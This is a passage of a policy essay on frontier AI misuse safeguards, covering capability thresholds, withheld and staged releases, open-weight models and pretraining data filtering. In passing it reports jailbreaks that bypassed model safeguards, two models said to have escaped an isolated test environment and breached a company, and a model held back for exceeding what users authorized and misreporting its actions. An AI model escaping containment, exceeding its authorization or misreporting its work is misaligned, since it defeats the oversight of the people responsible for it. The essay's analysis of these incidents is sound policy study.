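Still, OpenAI applied the precautionary rule at its highest cyber threshold. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, moved testing to isolated environments, and began monitoring for risky actions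 whenever the model was used as an agent. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI stated that the model did meet the Critical threshold, so waiting for that finding would have delayed its preparations by nearly four weeks.

The question is still unresolved for biology. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as if they do. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, but it means a threshold can stay in force for a long time without anyone learning whether a model has crossed it.

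### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic found it hard to keep to fixed rules. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review of the first year. The original version, from September 2023, called for a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in scale. By October 2024, the company had admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict margins with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason before it answered. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk and rewrote the policy to be more flexible.

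Anthropic next had trouble applying the threshold for automated AI research. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, rather than rely only on the claim that the model was below the threshold.

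Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, even if its competitors carried on. Version 3.0 removed those commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy requires published safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all the company's deployed models. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release. According to this summary, the company now puts less weight on deciding whether a model has reached particular thresholds and more on its overall assessment of risk.

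A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its competitors don't, one of them will develop the dangerous ability anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions. An overall assessment can also include evidence that a yes-or-no threshold leaves out. But the old commitment limited what Anthropic could do after an unwelcome test result, when the pressure to reinterpret the result would be greatest. A risk report lets outsiders criticize the company's decision but doesn't require the company to stop. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is.

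It also changed what the upper biological threshold measures. In March 2025 it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons, saying this would better track the threat it was worried about. In the system card published that September, the test is whether the model can functionally replace scarce experts. This standard is demanding because a model can save a team of experts months of work without replacing any of them.

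In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the March 2025 wording, that might have been enough for the model to cross the threshold.

### What developers still claim their models cannot do

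Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says strong safeguards made Fable's general release possible. At the lower biological threshold, the company no longer makes an inability argument for its strongest models.

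Anthropic still makes a limited inability argument for weaker models. It thinks Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it is uncertain about this. For the strongest models, the remaining claims are that they fall below the upper thresholds, meaning they cannot replace world-leading weapons scientists or run novel cyberattacks entirely by themselves.

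Anthropic's most detailed evidence for the first claim concerns Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks used to test for CB-1, above the 0.80 mark. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. These results do not support an inability argument, so the case that the model has not reached CB-2 rests mainly on what happened when people worked with it.

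In one exercise, experts in biology and chemistry developed attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 meant the help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant the model offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No one gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, while two chemists gave it a 3 and a third gave it a 0.

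In a second exercise, which had a harmless goal, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists' work, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

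Anthropic agrees with the organizers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is uncomfortably close to the ability CB-2 describes, although only five teams took part, an ordinary specialist is not one of the world's best, and nobody had to make the plan work in a laboratory. Even with these important caveats, the exercise is weaker evidence of inability than the expert ratings are.

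Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on weaknesses that testers kept finding. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It accepted a user's framing of a problem instead of challenging it. Its plans were overoptimistic, and figures it stated confidently turned out to be guesses. It also sometimes misstated the conclusions of papers that it cited correctly. Better prompting and software reduced some of these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

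Some of these weaknesses may be specific to the version of the model that the experts used. Most of the human testing involved an earlier version trained without the usual refusals, and Anthropic suspects that it showed the weaknesses more strongly than the finished model. The company says that this modestly reduces its confidence. Such a difference undermines an inability argument, because testers who work with a weaker version will underestimate what the finished model can do.

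Anthropic's automated tests are less reassuring. In one, Mythos 5.1 had to predict whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would still package DNA. Working from its own knowledge, it did better than a simple application of a specialized protein model, which was the mark Anthropic had set for notable ability. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but far from sufficient for designing new viruses, so passing the test does not show that the model can design them. But Anthropic can no longer cite failure on this test as good evidence that it can't.

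In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR points out this dependence on labor-intensive work with human experts. Such exercises are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, but they are slow, involve few people, and depend on how well those people use the model.

The evidence for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, is similar. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card's results from an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The model therefore saves people considerably more time than Opus 5.5 did, but the claim that it cannot replace the best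 experts is based on its poor judgment.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not reached CB-2 but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The complaint is fair, because a threshold is useful when the developer commits to it before seeing the results, and outsiders cannot tell from "replace a world-leading expert" which score or rating would count. Anthropic has been clearer elsewhere. It expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85% on an internal test of diagnosing engineering problems, so a lower score is evidence against that ability.

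Anthropic says its models fall short of CB-2, but it has still tightened their safeguards. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because people who want to do harm can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The finding that a model falls short of the threshold therefore matters less than it would if Anthropic tightened safeguards only once a model reached it.

### Different labels for similar cyber abilities

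OpenAI can no longer claim that Astra is incapable of reaching the company's highest cyber threshold. Anthropic still makes an inability claim for Mythos, despite the model's strong results. In a test built with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes into working attacks on part of an older version of the browser. Anthropic counted 245 successes in 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, but a 98% success rate leaves little room to measure further progress.

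Another test gave the model up-to-date software and no hints about where the flaws were. Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 of roughly 830 targets, up from 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 but had not yet shown novel offensive ability. According to Mowshowitz, the company says Mythos 5.2 has not reached Tier 2 either, although it scores close to the maximum on one of the main exploit tests.

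OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so the labels do not show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos. OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met in either of two ways. A model that finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-protected systems is Critical even if it cannot plan a campaign. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires all three of complete autonomy, new offensive methods and adaptive persistence. The same model could therefore be Critical at OpenAI and Tier 1 at Anthropic.

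Anthropic also makes the narrower claim that the public version, Fable 5.1, gives users no more help with cyberattacks than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It bases this on its tests of cyber ability, which Fable 5.1's classifiers consistently caught. When the classifiers flag a cyber request, the system usually passes it to Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the same arrangement for Fable 5.2, which sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

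This resembles an inability argument, but it depends entirely on judging individual requests, because Fable's underlying model has all of Mythos's abilities. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also uses a moving baseline, which OpenAI avoids by referring to 2021. The comparison shows that Fable adds little to the help attackers could already get from Anthropic, but not that this existing help was small.

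### A disputed threshold for AI research

Anthropic's decision about automated AI research shows how much the outcome depends on what must be proved and who must prove it. This threshold is not about misuse, but it is numerical, so the reasoning is easier to follow. A model can cross it by dramatically accelerating AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean at least doubling the rate. Mowshowitz reports an estimate of 1.88 times for Mythos 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic recalculated the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were at least 2.

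The best estimate is below the threshold, but the interval includes 2, so these figures neither show a doubling nor rule one out. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could say this with confidence, and the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025 seems to support the objection.

The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold after all, because the policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration. It based this conclusion on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Counting expectations can trigger safeguards before any test does, but it also weakens the link between the rule and the tests, because the company decides what it expects.

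### Should there be a limit on general ability?

To set any of these thresholds, a developer must first name the danger. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

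Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *p_N* are the probabilities it gave to the *N* words that actually came next, then

*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)*

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and requires no experts in virology or hacking. Unlike thresholds for particular abilities, a limit based on perplexity would also apply to dangers that nobody has thought of.

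Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Models first learn to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks such as writing software. This later training can greatly improve a model's work without improving its predictions, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

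A developer can game the measure without any skill. Suppose a model gives each correct word a probability of 0.8, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer adds a step that flattens the probabilities, so that the correct word gets 0.5 and the perplexity rises to 2. The correct word is still the most probable, so a user who always takes the most probable word gets exactly the same text. Inspectors could forbid this trick, but they would need access to the model and a way to detect subtler ones.

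A better measure of general ability would avoid some of these problems, but it would still be a poor guide to misuse unless dangerous abilities rose closely in step with general ones. Anthropic's figures give reason to doubt that they do. On its index of general ability, which combines many tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, a gap well within the margin of error. A limit on general ability would have treated the two models as almost equal, yet in the Firefox test Opus 5 produced working attacks in 52% of attempts and Mythos 5.1 in 98%.

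## Withholding a model or limiting who can use it

When a model crosses a capability threshold, or its developer cannot show that it hasn't, the developer can restrict who uses the model instead of removing its abilities. The restrictions range from withholding the model entirely to offering the public a filtered version, and each requires someone to make a different kind of judgment.

### From no release to a weaker public version

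The strictest option is to shelve the model, so that not even the developer's own staff use it. The developer judges the model once and never has to assess a user or a request. This works as well for a superhuman model as for a weak one, because the model produces no answers that anyone would need to understand. However, it also prevents anyone from benefiting from the model.

A developer can also keep a model for internal use. Employees can then use it for research, but the company has to trust them and monitor what the model does on the company's systems.

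A developer can limit a model's release to organizations it has vetted, such as companies that maintain widely used software. This means judging users instead of requests. The developer can confirm that an applicant makes web browsers without understanding what the model will write for it. It is harder to know what each of the applicant's employees will do with the model, or whether someone will steal an employee's password.

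In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, either by admitting more people or by publishing more capable versions. Before each step, it has to judge whether the last one went well. Quick and visible harms would give it a reason to stop, but it would not see an attack that a criminal was still preparing in secret.

The mildest option is to offer the public a weaker version and keep a stronger one for vetted users. If the public version is the full model behind filters, every request has to be screened, which is unnecessary if it is a smaller model that lacks the dangerous ability. Researchers are also trying to build single models in which a developer can switch on such an ability only for vetted users.

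### GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, making weaker versions public before the full one, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. It announced in February that GPT-2 could write convincing fake news, and it withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It began releasing larger and larger versions in May and published the full model in November. By then, the harms it feared had not appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere.

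GPT-2's smaller versions were weaker. No prompt could make one of them write like the full model, so OpenAI did not have to judge what people asked for. The engineer Chip Huyen thought the staged release did little good because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent. For the next seven years, companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them.

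### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, published on April 7, 2026, explained why the company would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the 1,000 runs that found this and several other flaws cost only $20,000 in computing. Mythos Preview also produced working attacks on part of Firefox in 72% of attempts, while Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded in less than 1%.

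Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected other developers to build similarly capable models soon and wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had one.

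Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to eventually offer the public other models of the same class. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. The public got a comparable model on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave vetted organizations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. By then Glasswing had grown from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In October, Anthropic opened three access tiers that security teams can apply for and began moving Glasswing's members into one of them.

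Keeping Mythos 5's cyber abilities from the public therefore depended on Fable 5's filters. On June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. To comply, it suspended Fable for every customer. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* links the order to reports that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that unlocked the blocked cyber abilities.

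Anthropic replied that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were far more effective than any earlier ones. Both points may be right, but Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the public because it considered the unfiltered model too dangerous, and a jailbreak gives the public some of what Anthropic was withholding.

### The release pause of November 2026

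On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company's safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying the setbacks had caused "costly delays".

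Outsiders can't easily assess how much withholding a model costs the company. Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so its current products were already on sale. It also objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. That objection is sound, although a company that wanted only good publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it than holding back its best products.

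Anthropic intends to resume general releases once its misuse filters improve. It did the same with Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that the company had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. In both cases, Anthropic withheld a model to gain time to improve how it judges requests. If filters can't keep up with what models write, such a pause could last indefinitely.

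In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short at staying within what users had asked for and authorized, and at telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. The decision had nothing to do with malicious users, and vetting users would not have solved the problem, because a model can exceed an honest user's instructions too.

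### Stolen weights and compromised users

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and the developer cannot take it back. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behavior accords with human values). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

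Vetting gets riskier as the list of users grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each organization has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its access, and that these chances are independent. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is

*1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%*

If each of 200 organizations independently has a 1% chance of letting an intruder in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. An intruder using a trusted organization's account is less dangerous than someone who has stolen the model's weights, since the developer can still monitor the account and close it. But the developer first has to notice that a trusted user is behaving suspiciously, which again means judging what people ask the model to do. This is difficult because a company searching its own software for flaws sends requests that look much like an attacker's.

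Vetted users may also attack other people's systems deliberately. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks. People disagree about whether that counts as misuse, and a developer that vets users has to take a position.

### How far open-weight models lag

Even perfect security protects only the developer's own model. Another company can build an equally capable one and publish its weights, after which anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it in private.

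In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long open-weight models take to match frontier models at cyberattacks. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag had shrunk from the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

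The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also found the model similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. AISI cautions that its own results cover only cyber ability and probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because its testers did not try to get the best performance out of each model.

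These tests did not show whether open-weight developers could match Mythos Preview's large jump. Z.ai came close within weeks. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

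Z.ai's two weeks of extra work did little to prevent misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding fault with a competitor, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

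GLM-5.3 is still well behind the best American models. The Straits Times reports that it completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different assessment. That gap matters for competition between companies, but the risk of misuse depends on when attackers can first do a particular kind of damage. Mythos-class models existed inside Anthropic in February, and something close to Mythos was available without effective safeguards by the end of August, about six months later.

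### Can withholding stop the spread, or only delay it?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation, a policy of keeping catastrophically dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely. They reason that advanced AI could help terrorists hack vital infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some terrorists will try, and that a single success could kill a great many people. They would track advanced chips to restrict where they go, secure the weights of dangerous models, and build in safeguards against harmful requests.

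In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts most of this description of the danger but thinks the remedy would fail. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so a government can hope to keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. An attacker who wants to bring down a power grid needs only a model good enough to do that, even if much better ones exist.

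Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a sizable plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive as they became less effective.

AISI's figures support the point about cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The arrival of GLM-5.3 also suggests that one careful company cannot keep an ability from spreading for long, though it doesn't show whether the much stricter controls that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose would work.

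Toner would use the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first appearance of an ability in leading models and its general availability. During that period, defenders know what is coming and can prepare for it. If *L* is the length of the lag, *W* is any additional warning from forecasts made before the ability exists, and *D* is the time that defenders need, they will be ready if

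*W + L ≥ D*

Developers can increase the lag, *L*, by withholding models for a while, which Toner supports. Better forecasts increase the warning time, *W*. If the lag is six months and a defense takes two years to build, someone has to foresee the danger at least 18 months before any model has the ability.

The same lag may be much more useful against hackers than against a biological attack, because a programmer can sometimes repair a flaw in an afternoon. Toner's suggestions for biology, which include universal flu vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, take far longer. Toner admits that the lag may be too short if AI advances very quickly. Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly reply that a defense that is almost ready does not stop a pandemic. The disagreement is about whether strict controls that a free society would accept could do any better.

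### How well Glasswing used the time

Glasswing is a practical test of Toner's idea, since Anthropic gave defenders a strong model months before attackers had anything similar. It succeeded at finding flaws, and Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 in critical software.

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. When Anthropic announced the project in April, 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, according to Understanding AI. That figure doesn't measure how well the software's maintainers did afterwards. They had less than five months to patch the flaws before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

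Maintainers can fix the worst flaws first, and they may work faster as AI tools take over more of the repairs. But attackers can now use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws, and a flaw remains dangerous until it is repaired, even if its maintainer knows about it. A longer delay would have helped, and so would more people to write, check and install the repairs.

### Models that may never be safe to release

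Some people inside the leading companies now doubt that temporary delays will be enough. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep all future frontier models internal.

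The sources are anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders cannot check how dangerous the models are. Anthropic did not dispute the general concern. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

Recent events support the spokesperson's view. CBS News reports that in the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and breached the AI company Hugging Face. They did this without a malicious customer directing them. Keeping models internal protects the public from customers who would misuse them, but it does not control the models themselves. The employees who spoke to Mills describe the newest models as hard or impossible to contain in internal tests.

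A company that never releases a model must also keep its weights secret for as long as the model remains dangerous, and its rivals must show the same restraint. In the essay that Lotz describes, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by holding Mythos back for four months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company can raise standards across the industry most effectively when it is ahead, which gives even a cautious company a reason to resume releases.

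Companies could also keep a model internal and sell only what it produces. If the product is a mathematical proof, a computer can check it, and reading it is unlikely to hurt anybody. If the product is a new chemical compound or a long piece of software, someone has to decide whether it is safe to hand over, and they may not understand a superhuman model's work well enough to tell.

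## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data

With data filtering, a developer tries to avoid building a dangerous model at all, rather than building one and having to guard it for as long as it exists. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict text. If the developer removes the documents that teach a hazardous subject before pretraining starts, the model should not learn that subject.

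### How a filter works

The fullest public account is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They wanted models with little knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons. As a proxy for real weapons instructions, they used facts about virology and laboratory technique that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need.

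The filter starts with a keyword search. Experts had already picked out scientific papers that contained proxy knowledge. A language model read 15,231 of them and listed technical terms that rarely turn up in ordinary writing. After further checks, the team had 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library". A program then searched all 410 million documents in the main training set. More than 91% contained fewer than two of the terms and passed the filter without further screening.

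A classifier then scores each flagged document by how likely it is to contain proxy knowledge. The team trained its classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, including many general biology papers that it should learn to keep. The filter deletes documents that score above a chosen threshold. The developer then trains a new model from scratch, because deleting a document doesn't remove what an existing model has already learned from it.

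A developer who would rather lose good documents than miss bad ones can skip the classifier and delete everything the keyword search flags. The team's "strong filter" did this, removing 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that had more scientific text. The "weak filter" added the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% there. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, even when the classifier checked flagged documents in both stages.

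When developers filter training data, they judge documents once, before the model is released, instead of judging each user's requests. Users can repeatedly reword a prompt to get past a classifier, but the documents being filtered, such as old virology papers, were not written to evade one.

However, someone still has to recognize in advance what is hazardous. The keyword list and the classifier are both based on the judgment of the experts who chose the original papers. If those experts overlooked a dangerous line of research, the filter will probably leave it in. Mistakes are also expensive to correct. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer may not learn that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

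### What the filtered models did not know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, with enough text added to keep the total the same.

The team measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, and found that many could be answered correctly without the knowledge they were meant to test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw the four options but not the question scored between 50% and 55%. The team therefore made a version without the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. It also made a fill-in test that never shows the model the options together. The answer to which the model assigns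 the highest probability counts as its choice.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiple-choice test | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Multiple choice without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Fill-in test | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four tests of general ability | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their general ability barely changed. The model with the strong filter scored half a point lower than the unfiltered one, and the model with the weak filter scored slightly higher.

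The top row shows a problem with basing an inability argument on multiple-choice scores. Both filtered models scored well above chance on the full test, but lower than someone who knows no biology would by always picking the longest answer. A score of 40% could therefore mean that a model has kept some dangerous knowledge or that it is good at taking tests.

The fill-in result is better evidence, but the unfiltered model scored only 36% on that test, so there was little knowledge to remove. The team planned to train its models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the public test. These models are far weaker than the systems that worry developers.

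In addition to filtering, the team tried teaching the models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

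### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further on the material that was filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the hazardous topics, and the models resisted relearning the material better than any that relied on later safeguards. Many other methods fail even when the further training uses harmless text. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous topics.

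The computing needed to overcome this protection costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run needs about $50 of rented hardware. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to put together, and assembling genuinely dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would need to prepare the text.

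When the missing data is public, this obstacle disappears. Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and someone might use them to help design a dangerous virus. Filtering is unusually easy here because databases record which organism each protein comes from, so nobody has to judge whether a document is hazardous. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed as good on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences, which anyone can download, restored its performance for less than $80.

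The average also hid large differences between viruses. Filtering mostly damaged predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest model was almost as accurate as it would have been without filtering. A developer who reported only the average would have misled readers about what the model could no longer do.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers on the hazardous topics, and gave the models each question with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could find the answers in the abstracts, even though they had not learned the facts in training. A filtered model with a search engine can therefore use whatever it finds.

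The researchers reply that a person with the same search engine could find the page without the model's help. That is a fair point when the answer is in one abstract, but less reassuring if a novice needs the model to understand fifty papers and combine them. Combining filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers trained the models further and then supplied the abstract, every defense they tested failed.

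### Anthropic's experiment

Also in August 2025, Anthropic published a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to spot harmful documents. The method that used the least compute counted the names of dangerous substances and similar terms. The one that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each document and compare it with written rules.

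They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they had Claude write some, by answering harmful and harmless science questions. They scored every method except the name-counting one by *F1*, which combines precision, *P* (the share of flagged documents that are harmful), with recall, *R* (the share of harmful documents that the method flags):

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

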